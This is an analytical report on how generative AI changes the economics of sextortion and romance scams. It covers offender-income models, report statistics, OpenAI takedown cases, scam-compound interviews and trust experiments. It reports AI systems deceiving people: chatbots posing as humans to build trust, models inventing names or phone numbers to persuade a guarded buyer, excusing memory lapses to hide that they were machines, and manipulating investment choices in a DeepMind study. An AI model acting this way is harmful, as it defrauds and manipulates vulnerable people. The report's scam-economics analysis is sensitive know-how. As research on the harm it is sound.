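|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | $1,200 | $13.8 | – |
| First messages take no time | 70.0 | $1,200 | $17.1 | 24% |
| Chats take 6 minutes, not 30 | 46.7 | $1,200 | $25.7 | 86% |
| 150 people reply, not 100 | 121.7 | $1,800 | $14.8 | 7% |
| 30 people send an image, not 20 | 96.7 | $1,800 | $18.6 | 34% |
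| 9 people pay, not 6 | 86.7 | $1,800 | $20.8 | 50% |

Each of the last three changes produces three more paying victims, but their value to the offender differs greatly. Extra replies lead to more chats and threats, and that added work offsets most of the gain. Extra payments require no further work. An improvement of the same size is therefore worth more near the end of the script, when the offender has already done most of the work.

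Only one of these shares, six payments from 20 people, resembles a measured figure. It equals 30%, the same as in the Danish police files. Those files cover only victims, so they can't supply the share of people who reply or send an image. An analyst should try a range of values and check whether the conclusion holds.

### The bottleneck rule

In the example, first messages take up 19% of the offender's time, so software that fully automates them can save at most that 19%. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same argument in 1967 about computers with several processors, and people now call it Amdahl's law. If one part of a job takes a share p of the total time, and a tool makes that part s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s) times faster.

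Chats take up 58% of the time in the example, so making them five times faster makes the whole job 1.86 times faster, which is the 86% gain in the table. Even if chats took no time, the whole job would be only 2.36 times faster, because the offender would still have to send messages and make threats.

Speeding up one step can shift the bottleneck to another. Once chats take six minutes, first messages account for 36% of the remaining time, and eliminating that time raises hourly income by 56%, compared with 24% if chats haven't been shortened. With both tools, the offender earns $40 an hour. It's worth testing tools together as well as separately, because one that has little effect by itself may matter much more after another has removed a bigger obstacle.

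For romance scams, the limit is probably much higher. If conversation took up 95% of a scammer's time, automating all of it could raise his hourly income twentyfold, provided he could find enough new victims and enough accounts to receive their money. Once either ran short, faster conversation would earn him nothing more.

The formula leaves out spending on tools and accounts, so the analyst has to subtract it from income. A money mule's 20% cut lowers every income in the table by a fifth but leaves the percentage gains unchanged.

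Skill is harder to include. Suppose a beginner persuades only ten people to send an image, while an experienced offender persuades 20, and so the beginner earns about $7.80 an hour. A tool that brought him up to the experienced offender's level would raise his hourly income by 77% but leave the experienced offender's unchanged. The larger effect might be on how many people take up the crime, which the hourly income of existing offenders doesn't measure.

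Also, income per hour measures how tempting the crime is, not how much harm it does. An offender whose chats become five times faster could keep working 87 hours and threaten 37 people instead of 20. He could also make his usual $1,200 in 47 hours and stop, leaving the number of victims the same. I expect most offenders would do more of the crime when it pays better, but that is an assumption about behaviour that we can't test with arithmetic.

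### Rising reports

Reports of sextortion have risen while AI has improved, and some accounts link the two. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* makes the link in its title, but the sharpest increase it describes is in reports of child sex trafficking, and it attributes much of that increase to a new reporting law.

By August 2026, NCMEC had received more than 40,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors, according to Frontline, compared with 50,000 in all of 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 60,000 (20% more than in 2025) if the count runs to the end of August, or nearly 69,000 (37% more) if it stops at the end of July. Rasmussen and Poulsen write that Danish police received 1,842 sextortion reports in 2025, four times as many as in 2021.

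The rise began too early for language models to have started it. NCIS notes that the FBI saw a sharp increase in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT made language models widely available. Australian reports rose from just under 600 in the first quarter of 2022 to more than 1,700 in the first quarter of 2023, a period mostly before ChatGPT. An earlier wave came before any of these tools. NPCC (2016), the council of British police chiefs, counted 864 cases of webcam blackmail for money by late November 2016, more than double an earlier figure.

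Growth hasn't obviously accelerated since then, either. NCMEC's count rose by about 150% from 2022 to 2023, and by roughly 35% to 40% in each of the next two years, while AI models improved greatly. NCIS also reports a 7,200% increase from 2021 to 2022, but this implies fewer than 150 reports in 2021. NCMEC began tracking the trend in 2022, so much of that increase may be due to the start of tracking.

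Faked images can account for only a small part of the Danish increase. The Danish police have seen a marked rise in cases with AI-made images, but manipulated images of any kind appeared in only 7% of the files Rasmussen and Poulsen coded. If 7% of all 1,842 reports in 2025 involved such images, the remaining reports would still be about 3.7 times the 2021 total. This calculation doesn't cover the use of AI in profiles or conversations, which is rarely evident from the police files.

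### Changes in who reports

Most of NCMEC's sextortion reports come from platforms. Since May 2024, an American law called the REPORT Act has required platforms to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, a category that includes financial sextortion. Platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, an increase that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* attributes to the law.

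Half-yearly figures suggest that the law also affected sextortion reports. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* gives 13,842 reports of financial sextortion for the first half of 2024 and 23,593 for the first half of 2025. Subtracting these from the annual totals leaves about 22,000 for the second half of 2024 and 26,000 for the second half of 2025. Reports rose by about 60% between the two halves of 2024, just as the law came in, and by about 19% over the following year.

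The annual totals are rounded, and NCMEC may have revised its counts, so this is only suggestive. The law probably affected sextortion less than other forms of enticement. Enticement reports as a whole rose by 158% in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, compared with 37% for financial sextortion. The law also doesn't easily explain the continued growth in 2026, because it had been in force since 2024.

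A single company can also change the totals. Five companies made more than 75% of all platform reports to NCMEC in 2025, so better detection at one of them could look like a nationwide rise in crime. NCIS points out that AI itself may improve detection, which would raise the number of reports without adding victims.

Most of the Danish reports come from victims, so the figures depend less on American platforms but are more sensitive to publicity. Danish police, a bank and Save the Children have warned the public about sextortion, which may have encouraged victims to come forward.

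### Other causes of a real increase

At least part of the increase is probably real. Frontline cites American researchers who found that the share of middle and high school students reporting that they had experienced sextortion tripled in a decade, to nearly 15%. A survey like this doesn't depend on what platforms report, though students may have become more willing to call an experience sextortion. Most of that decade came before modern language models, and comparing only its start and end doesn't show when the increase happened.

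Offenders had reasons besides AI to expand. Frontline reports that the profits have attracted organised groups in West Africa and Southeast Asia, and the Daily Sitka Sentinel describes blackmail scripts circulating openly online and among friends. TikTok also began allowing images in private messages, and encryption hid more conversations from platform companies. In Denmark, the share of people who had recently used a dating site or app rose from 7% in 2017 to 11% in 2025.

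The share of Norwegian children who said they had shared a nude picture in the past year fell from 15% in 2022 to 9% in 2024, according to a survey that NCIS cites. These figures don't support one plausible cause in Norway, that more children were sending nude pictures and so giving offenders more opportunities.

AI may have contributed to the growth since 2023, but these figures give no way of estimating how much.

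### Loss figures and complaints that mention AI

Official figures on complaints and losses are another check. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, most of them from Americans. Extortion complaints, which include sextortion, rose from 48,223 in 2023 to 86,415 in 2024, but only to 89,129 in 2025. Extortion losses fell by 14% in 2025, to $122 million. Romance scam complaints barely changed from 2023 to 2024, then rose by 29% in 2025, when losses rose by 38% to $929 million.

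The romance figures are consistent with a growing contribution from AI, but also with a general rise in fraud or in reporting, since complaints about fake technical support rose by 33% and those about people posing as government officials by 87%.

The $929 million is also an imprecise measure of romance scams. It includes losses from "grandparent" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. The FBI also assigns each complaint only one crime type, so many romance-baiting cases probably appear under investment fraud. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost victims $7.2 billion, though not all of it began with a fake relationship.

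The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. It includes any complaint that mentions AI, so the count would include someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme even if the scammers used no AI. It would miss someone who never realized they were talking to a chatbot. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses.

AI was mentioned in 626 of the 23,159 romance complaints (2.7%) and 1,764 of the 89,129 extortion complaints (2.0%). The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by crime type adds up to about 13,500, well short of the 22,364 total, and the FBI does not explain the gap in its report. If the missing complaints had the same mix of crimes as the rest, the shares would rise to about 4.5% and 3.3%. It isn't possible to identify a trend from these numbers, because the centre did not record AI-related complaints as a category in the two previous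 years. The numbers include only victims who noticed or suspected AI, so the true share of cases could be much higher.

NCMEC's AI figures are even less useful for this purpose. Of the 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, more than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had detected possible abuse images in data for training AI models. Those reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. The total also covers every kind of child sexual exploitation, so it doesn't measure how many extorters used AI.

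### Data that could separate the causes

Monthly counts for each platform, with victims' own reports listed separately, would help most in telling a real increase from a change in reporting. A jump at a single company would suggest a change in its product or its detection. A rise on many platforms at once, along with more reports from victims, would be better evidence of a real increase. Researchers would also need to know when each company changed its detection methods. A survey that asked the same questions every year, including a separate question about demands for money, would provide a measure that doesn't depend on reports.

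Comparing languages could isolate part of AI's effect. If better writing and translation matter, victimisation should grow faster among speakers of small languages, in which offenders used to write badly, than among English speakers. To test this, police would have to record the language of every conversation over several years. The Danish files, in which most conversations were in English, are a start.

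The most direct evidence would come from offenders' devices and AI companies' records. Police could compare how many people an offender contacted, and how many paid, before and after he began using a model. An AI company could work with police to check whether an offender had fewer victims after it closed his account, compared with similar offenders who kept theirs. A small drop could mean that the model had been of little use to him or that he had quickly switched to another, and records from his phone could show which.

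## Making profiles, choosing targets and sending first messages

Records from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, show scammers using its models at each of the first four steps: preparation, target selection, first contact and the move to a private channel. Scammers did all four before such models existed, so how much the models help depends on what they replaced.

### Scam groups that used ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most detailed case. A group very likely based in Cambodia advertised a fake dating and escort service to men in Indonesia. It used ChatGPT to write the ads and create a logo and a picture of a fictitious receptionist. It paid to show the ads on social media to men interested in luxury lifestyles. Men who followed the link reached a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent them to Telegram, where human workers and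 automated replies continued the conversation.

The group found men through targeted ads and used a chatbot for first contact. OpenAI thought the ads were a key reason people responded. The group could have bought the same ads and paid people to play the receptionist, so the chatbot probably helped mainly by letting fewer workers answer more men.

Other groups mostly used AI for simpler work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts that used AI to translate and write comments for a romance-baiting network on X, Facebook, Instagram and LINE. Many of the comments were replies to posts about golf by American men in their forties who worked in medicine. Later that year, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reported that networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria most often used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as translation. One Cambodian group also had ChatGPT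 write detailed biographies of fake investment experts and then messages in their voices. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network around the Cambodian city of Poipet that used ChatGPT to research material for dating profiles, translate chats and make pictures of forged passports.

OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts these groups had. The Indonesian case involved "a cluster" of ChatGPT accounts and one customer who had connected the model to other software. OpenAI first says this group was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but later says only that, based on the scammers' own messages, it may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time. The second statement is safer because many targets never pay.

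These cases can't show what share of scam groups use AI. OpenAI sees only people who use its products, so it would miss a group that runs a downloadable model on its own computers, and it publishes only some of the cases it catches. Interviews with people from scam compounds suggest that AI use is common there. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 34 insiders who were asked about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. OpenAI doesn't describe any of these groups as practising sextortion, so its reports are much better evidence about romance scams.

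### Preparation

Scammers could already get pictures easily. According to Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, they commonly take photos from earlier victims, models or random social media users, and often reuse an entire profile after changing a few details. Some also forge passports and bank statements or use another person's real documents.

If a scammer uses a stolen photograph, a suspicious victim may search for it online and find the real owner. The scammer may also not have enough pictures of the same person to keep up a long conversation. Image generators help with both problems, since a newly made face has no history online and the scammer can make more pictures of it. NCIS expects these larger galleries to make fake profiles more convincing.

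The OpenAI cases show that scammers make such material, but not that it works better than what they used before. Testing that would require comparing reply rates for profiles with generated pictures and profiles with stolen ones. Any benefit is probably greater in romance scams than in sextortion, where the victim may have less than an hour to become suspicious and ask for another photograph.

A profile needs more than a picture. Offenders who target Norwegians often set a false location and collect local friends so that the profile seems to belong to someone in the community. Offenders also need an account that the platform won't immediately delete. Gressel and colleagues found that compounds often set up profiles with identity documents that cost $70 to $100.

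In the previous section's invented sextortion example, the offender earned $1.20 for every first message. If he paid the same $70 for an account and sent 1,000 messages before losing it, the account would cost him 7 cents per message. If he lost it after 100 messages, it would cost 70 cents per message, more than half his income. A sextorter may pay less for an account than a compound does, but free pictures wouldn't reduce that cost. Platforms that delete fake accounts quickly could therefore hurt sextorters more than image generators that refuse to make portraits.

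A language model that writes a fake investment site for free also saves very little for a group that hopes to take tens of thousands of dollars from a single victim. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a group could buy a copy of such a site, with the source code, for a little over $200.

Some criminals also sell AI-made identities. In the Irish Examiner's *Interpol*, the police organisation describes "synthetic identity kits" with video avatars and cloned voices, and estimates that fraud with AI is 4.5 times more profitable than fraud without it. This estimate measures how much AI adds to profits only if the groups that use AI are otherwise similar to those that don't. Groups that use AI might be larger, have more money or choose richer victims, and so might have earned more anyway.

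### Target selection

Software that reads public profiles could let scammers look for signs of wealth or loneliness with little more effort than messaging everyone. Some scammers already avoid the search by buying lists of earlier victims. NCIS warns that offenders may use AI to find wealthy or high-status victims, but this is a forecast, not something it observed.

The closest experimental evidence concerns phishing, the use of deceptive messages to make people click a link or give away a password. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, Heiding et al. (2026) built a tool that searched for public information about each recipient and used it to write a personalized email. In the first version of their results, from December 2024, the tool found accurate and useful information for 88% of the 101 participants. 54% of recipients clicked the link in its emails, the same share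 as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails.

This tool would save time for a criminal who already wrote good personal emails, but it wouldn't get them more clicks. A criminal who sent everybody the same generic email might get more than four times as many clicks by using it. According to The Debrief, the researchers estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable against groups of around 10,000 people. The gain would be much smaller for someone who writes to only a few people, because they have little work to automate.

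The trial is only indirect evidence about romance scams and sextortion. The researchers had already recruited the recipients, so the tool personalised messages but didn't have to pick promising targets. Clicking a link also takes much less trust than sending an intimate picture or investing savings. But language models have improved greatly since 2024, so these results may understate what current tools can do with a profile.

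For sextortion, it isn't clear what the software should look for, because the Norwegian victims had so little in common apart from a difference in payments by age. About half of adult victims paid, and those who did paid NOK 10,000 on average, while a fifth of children paid, with an average of NOK 2,800. Offenders therefore received an average of about NOK 5,000 per adult victim and NOK 560 per child. An offender can target adults by using a dating app, without any AI.

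Romance-baiting groups do more selection, much of it after first contact. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to find out each person's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The scam team then decided whether to continue. A chatbot could ask far more people the same questions, which may be more useful than software that guesses the answers from public profiles.

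### First contact and language

Poor grammar used to be a familiar warning sign of a scam. Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025) argues that chatbots have made this sign useless by helping people write correctly in languages they don't speak well. This makes some advice to victims out of date, but it doesn't show that poor grammar had been holding offenders back.

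Language often wasn't a barrier in sextortion. Most of the conversations that Rasmussen and Poulsen studied were in English, and an offender who poses as a foreigner doesn't need good Danish. NSK's *Sextortion med økonomisk motiv* (2026), the Danish police analysis of offenders by country, found that English was typical of cases linked to the Philippines, with victims mostly aged 18 to 29, and to Nigeria, with victims mostly aged 12 to 24.

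Offenders linked to the Ivory Coast instead posed as young Danish girls, and several of their chats showed signs of a translation tool. Most of their victims were aged 12 to 17. Better translation might therefore put more children at risk, even if it made little difference to adults, because some children read English poorly and a girl from a nearby town may seem safer than a stranger abroad. This conclusion is tentative because few of the conversations were in Danish, and the Ivorian offenders may reach children for other reasons, such as the platform they use.

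Good language probably matters less once the offender has an image. NSK reproduces a threat from a case linked to Nigeria that contains many spelling mistakes. By then the victim knows he is dealing with a criminal, so correcting the spelling with a language model might not make him more likely to pay.

Romance scams depend more on language because the scammer has to sound like a suitable partner for months. The compound insiders said scammers routinely use AI to translate messages and polish their tone. AI may do this better than ordinary translation programs, which can convey the meaning of a sentence but still make a supposed businesswoman sound odd. Researchers could test this by showing native speakers the same scam messages translated both ways and asking which writer they would answer.

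Some groups have also begun to use language models to vary their greetings, though fewer than 35% of the insiders mentioned it. Variety makes it harder for a platform to find a scam campaign by looking for identical messages. Platforms can filter for suspicious intent instead. In a test by Heiding et al., the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. A scammer's first greeting also often contains no link or request, so it gives a filter much less evidence than a phishing email does.

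### Why a crude opening can be profitable

A more convincing first message has a drawback for the scammer, because it attracts replies from people who will later become suspicious and refuse to pay. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, by the security researcher Cormac Herley (2012), used this to explain why some scammers told implausible stories about West African riches. Sending an email cost almost nothing, but answering replies took time. An absurd story put off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spent his time on the people most likely to pay.

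Suppose a scammer sends 10,000 messages, receives $500 from each person who pays, and has to hold a conversation with everyone who replies.

| | Crude opening | Convincing opening |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 20 | 500 |
| People who eventually pay | 10 | 30 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $25 | $4,500 | $2,500 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $1 | $4,980 | $14,500 |

The convincing message gets 480 more replies and 20 more payments than the crude one. At $25 per conversation, answering the extra replies costs $12,000 and brings in only $10,000, so the scammer does better with the crude message. At $1 per conversation, answering them costs $480. The convincing message becomes the better choice when a conversation costs less than about $21, and in this example switching to it triples the number of victims.

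Herley also showed that scammers may struggle to make money when potential victims are rare. If their share of the population falls tenfold, the number a scammer can profitably find may fall a thousandfold. He has to look for stronger signs of gullibility before spending time on anyone, so he rejects many people who would have paid. If AI reduces the time and money each conversation takes, he can take a chance on those people. Scammers could then target groups that were previously too small or too sceptical to be worth the effort.

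The theory fits the economics of labour, but Herley had little evidence about what worked. A reply on the blog Cognition and Culture, *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, points out that he counted which stories were common in scam emails without knowing which ones made money. Poor beginners might have sent most of the crude emails because they couldn't afford anything better, while a smaller number of polished scams earned more. If so, AI would help those beginners improve rather than overturn a clever strategy.

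Sextorters don't seem to follow Herley's strategy. They usually adopt a persona meant to appeal to many people, then filter targets by asking early for an intimate picture. They can drop anyone who refuses, so they have less need of a crude first message. Using AI for the conversations would still reduce the time they spend on people who never send anything.

### When replying is nearly free

Schneier and Raghavan (2023) applied Herley's argument to language models in *LLMs and Phishing*, soon after ChatGPT appeared. They wrote that the labour of persuading people, not the number who replied, limited scams, and predicted that one scammer with a laptop would be able to run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once.

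The price of the conversations is no longer much of an obstacle. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten commercially hosted language models play a seller who offers free furniture but wants a delivery fee in advance. The same model also played the buyer, in four versions from credulous to guarded. The simulated buyers paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations. Generating both sides of all 1,200 cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment.

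The payment rate is weak evidence of how real people would behave. Squire instructed every buyer to want the furniture and to be willing to pay for delivery, and most payments came by the third turn. When the model agreed to play the seller, the three less guarded buyers paid 87% to 92% of the time, but the guarded one, who wanted to know who the seller was, paid only 21% of the time. AI reduces the work of approaching sceptical people, but it doesn't necessarily make them easier to persuade. Some models did overcome the guarded buyer's doubts by inventing a name or phone number, which a real buyer could have checked.

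A courtship requires many more messages than a furniture sale, but even long conversations can be cheap. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system in which AI-written characters pose as victims so that researchers can study scammers. It reports contact with more than 500 scammer accounts over the whole project. The language model cost about $2 a day when the system was busiest, although people also supervised it.

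Researchers and scammers have disagreed about whether AI is cheaper than people. Heiding wrote in an online comment that AI phishing is more cost-efficient than even scammers in lower-income countries. Compound insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying to connect a model directly to their systems. Both could have been right, because phishing may take only one email, while a compound would have to build a system that keeps a story consistent for weeks. Compounds also already house their workers and pay them little. But the insiders were speaking in 2024 and 2025. Conversations now cost cents, so setting up the system and replacing banned accounts are probably bigger obstacles than the price of the model.

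A scammer who no longer has to save labour still has reason to avoid sceptics, because they may report his profile. In the invented example, the convincing message leads to 470 conversations with people who never pay, compared with 10 for the crude one. If one in ten of these people reports the profile, the scammer faces 47 reports instead of one. AI doesn't make those reports less damaging to him, and if the platform acts on them quickly, a crude opening might still be more profitable.

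### Moving to a private channel

Romance scammers move victims off the dating site or social network to get away from its monitoring and reporting tools, which also helps isolate the victim. Sextorters also move because a dating app reveals little about a person's friends. NCIS finds that the offender often gets the victim to connect on a more open platform, where he can see the friend list, before moving again to a service better suited to pictures and video. NSK found that the extortion itself most often took place on Telegram.

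AI can save the offender very little work by asking targets to change apps for him. In the invented sextortion example, he chats with 100 people and works for nearly 87 hours. If asking each of them to change apps took another minute, that would add less than 2% to his hours. A language model might get more people to agree by suggesting a better excuse, but neither the company reports nor the insider interviews show how often people refuse.

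An automated system can also combine this step with first contact, as the Indonesian chatbot did when it sent men to Telegram through a tracked link. The group then knew which advertisement had produced each new conversation and could spend more on the advertisements that worked. This kind of tracking is ordinary marketing technology and would have worked just as well if a person had done the chatbot's job.

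The move also divides the evidence between companies. The dating app has the first messages, the messaging service has the new account, and an AI company may have the later conversation if the scammer pastes it into a chatbot to translate it, so none of them can easily see the whole crime. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp. It had earlier passed its findings on the golf-themed network to other companies, which allowed Meta to trace the activity to what appeared to be a new compound in Cambodia.

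## Building trust through chat and video calls

Building trust takes up most of the labour in a romance scam, so AI could save more work there than at any other step. In the most direct study of this step, Gressel and colleagues interviewed people from scam compounds, then ran an experiment in which volunteers chatted for a week with both a person and a language model, without knowing that one of them was a model.

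### What compound insiders reported

The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts. For safety, they took notes instead of recording.

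Interviewers began asking about AI in late 2024, so only 34 of the interviews cover it. The 34 scam workers in those interviews all used ChatGPT daily. They used it to polish their drafts, translate them into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Cantonese, and suggest replies to victims' messages. They copied text between the chatbot and the messaging app, so a person still read each message and decided what to send.

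More automation than this was rare. Fewer than 35% of the 34 mentioned trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported that a model handled the whole trust-building stage or the whole scam, although the researchers saw growing automation of first contact and early trust-building.

The 34 insiders aren't a random sample, and some may have worked in the same compound. Interviews like these would also tend to miss a fully automated scam, because it would have no trafficked workers to escape and describe it.

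In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025), Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in a compound in Myanmar, says he saw criminals there use AI to commit large-scale fraud. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes how Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to another compound in Myanmar, posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and had four days to make each person fall in love. He said he typically chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built on American AI models.

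Records that Koorimannil smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in one month, or more than 1,600 a day. Most of them could have received little more than a greeting. Even if he had worked a 16-hour shift and written to only 100 people, each would have had less than ten minutes of his attention. AI may explain only part of this workload, since compound workers commonly handle dozens of conversations at once even without it.

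### Software for chat workers

The American nonprofit C4ADS, which investigates conflict and organised crime, examined two software products that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used (*Deceptive by Design*, 2026). One translates chats on 14 platforms into more than 100 languages and includes a role-play chatbot that can store information about a profession and suggest replies that fit it. The other gathers accounts from 15 platforms in one window, drafts automatic replies and lets scammers check whether a colleague has already contacted a target.

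The role-play chatbot could replace some of the help a mentor gives. A worker with little education could pose as an engineer and use the chatbot to get a plausible answer to a technical question without asking anyone.

AI translation also lets scam compounds use a wider range of workers. C4ADS points out that scam bosses no longer need people who speak the victims' languages, and that Chinese-speaking supervisors can read every chat in translation. AI therefore makes trafficked workers more useful to a compound, but also makes some of them easier to replace.

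It is less clear how much scammers gain from the software. C4ADS relied partly on advertisements, a job posting and the parts of the code it could read, which are better evidence of what the sellers offered than of what workers used. Scammers who bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm cited by AP. The same groups would have taken some of that money without the software, so the figure doesn't measure how much the software added.

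One of the two suppliers closed in December 2025, but the trade seems to have continued. According to Expert Insights' *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*, an investigator from TD Bank demonstrated similar translation and reply software at a security conference in 2026.

All these products are designed for a human operator. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise reports that the criminals the company banned repeatedly added AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it.

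### A week with a human and a model

To test whether a model could build trust by itself, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers through the first author's university and related networks. Thirty-two people started the main experiment and ten dropped out. The remaining 22 lived in 12 countries, and most had a university degree. They thought the study was about how people form relationships online.

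Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university staff member, and the other was a system built from two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with extra software that kept track of earlier conversations, replied at a human pace and restarted lapsed chats. Both partners followed plans based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

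The participants then rated how much they trusted each partner. The model's average score was higher (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would appear in fewer than 1% of such experiments if people trusted both partners equally). It had a clear lead in emotional trust and in how connected people felt. Its leads in reliability (p = 0.076) and on a scale of trust in online communication (p = 0.085) were less certain. The model persuaded 46% of participants (about 10 people) to install its app, compared with 18% (about 4) for the human partner.

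Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model. One called it a "very good listener", and another said the chats were "almost addictive". Some briefly suspected they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them decided they were not. When the model forgot somebody's name or introduced itself twice, it blamed a bad memory, and people accepted the excuse.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

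The app result is weaker than it looks. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but don't give a p-value. The correct value depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's, a standard test for paired answers (McNemar's exact test) gives p = 0.03. If only three of them did, p rises to 0.07, and if none did, to 0.18. Only the first case would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

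The two partners also recommended different apps. The model suggested a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve, while the human suggested a puzzle app. Some participants may have found a productivity app more useful, or wanted to do their new friend a favour. Having each partner recommend each app to half of the participants would have ruled out these explanations.

Installing a free app is a much smaller risk than investing savings. The partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a good reason to think the app was safe. The 46% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many people would send money to a stranger.

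In a real scam, many people stop replying, but the experiment couldn't measure this because participants had agreed to chat every day. The ten who dropped out gave reasons unrelated to the study, such as a lack of time, but people who enjoyed the chats may have been more likely to stay. This would probably raise both partners' scores, so it would distort the overall level of trust more than the gap between the partners.

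The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work, while the model was available all day. Participants may have preferred the model because it answered more often, not because it wrote better messages. A scam compound could get some of the same benefit by giving each worker fewer victims. The reason may not matter much to the scammer, though, because software can provide constant attention for much less money than a person can.

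Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that experienced scammers would probably have done better than the human partners in their study. But current models are much more capable than the two they used, and many scam victims know less about technology than the participants did. These biases are in opposite directions, and it is impossible to say which is larger.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, which can make people feel that they knew all along but doesn't explain how they picked the right partner. Guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the chats must have contained differences that people could recognise once they knew to look. Warning people that an online partner may be a machine might therefore help, although judging one partner alone is harder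 than choosing between two.

The result is evidence that a model from 2025 could compete with a briefly trained person for a week. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) overstates it as "direct empirical evidence" that AI outperforms human operators at building trust over time and getting people to comply.

### Larger studies of trust and persuasion

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, but larger studies have tested parts of the same question. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied 492 university students in 15-minute online exchanges. Participants answered a series of questions and read replies they thought a partner was writing live, but either real students or PaLM 2, an older Google model, had written them in advance.

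Among participants who believed their partner was human, the model created more closeness than the students did when the questions were personal and emotional, scoring 4.48 to 3.85 on a nine-step scale (p = 0.028). In small talk, the students scored higher, 4.33 to 3.82, but that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.091). Across both kinds of conversation, the model and the students did not differ significantly.

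The model's answers contained more about feelings, relationships and the self than the students' answers did, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. A model might have less of an advantage over a scammer, because honest students may hold back with a stranger, while a scammer who invents a life story has no reason to. The comparison also relied on answers from only six students and six invented characters, and all the exchanges were friendly and between people of the same gender.

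Participants who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner, though still closer than at the start. A scammer therefore gains something by hiding the AI, but a victim who discovers it may still feel attached.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The finance experiments are closest to romance-baiting. Participants divided an imaginary sum between two invented investment funds after either chatting with the model Gemini 3 Pro or reading cards that favoured one fund. They could then keep a small bonus, worth $1 in the American version, or stake it on their chosen strategy.

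People who had chatted with the model were significantly more likely to stake the bonus. In some chats, the researchers had told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In others, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. The share of people who staked the bonus did not differ significantly between the two kinds of chat. A romance-baiting group might therefore gain from a model that gives friendly, one-sided investment advice, even if it would refuse to threaten or frighten anyone.

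The experiments had no human persuader, so they can't show whether Gemini was more persuasive than a scammer. The results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so a model may not persuade people equally well everywhere.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared charity appeals written by models with appeals written by humans, including ordinary people with a financial incentive to write well. In two experiments, the models' appeals raised slightly more money. But writing a single appeal is a much simpler task than carrying on a courtship.

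All these studies suggest that models are at least as persuasive as ordinary people over short periods, but none compared models with experienced scammers or lasted longer than a week. Even if a model only matched a scam group's workers, the group could run the same number of chats with far fewer people.

### How much labour AI could replace

Gressel and colleagues mapped the staff of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using insiders' descriptions and figures that its personnel staff confirmed. About 87% (261 people) made first contact and built trust. The other 13% (39 people) persuaded victims to invest, laundered money, managed the division and ran its technology.

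Insiders said that workers handed victims over to senior staff after gaining their trust. That makes automation easier, because an AI model would only have to keep the conversation going until a person took over and persuaded the victim to invest.

The bottleneck rule gives the maximum this division could gain. The table assumes that the division keeps defrauding the same number of victims and that everyone is equally busy.

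| Conversations each chat worker can handle | Chat workers needed | Total staff | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 261 | 300 | 1.0 times |
| Twice as many | 131 | 170 | 1.8 times |
| Five times as many | 52 | 91 | 3.3 times |
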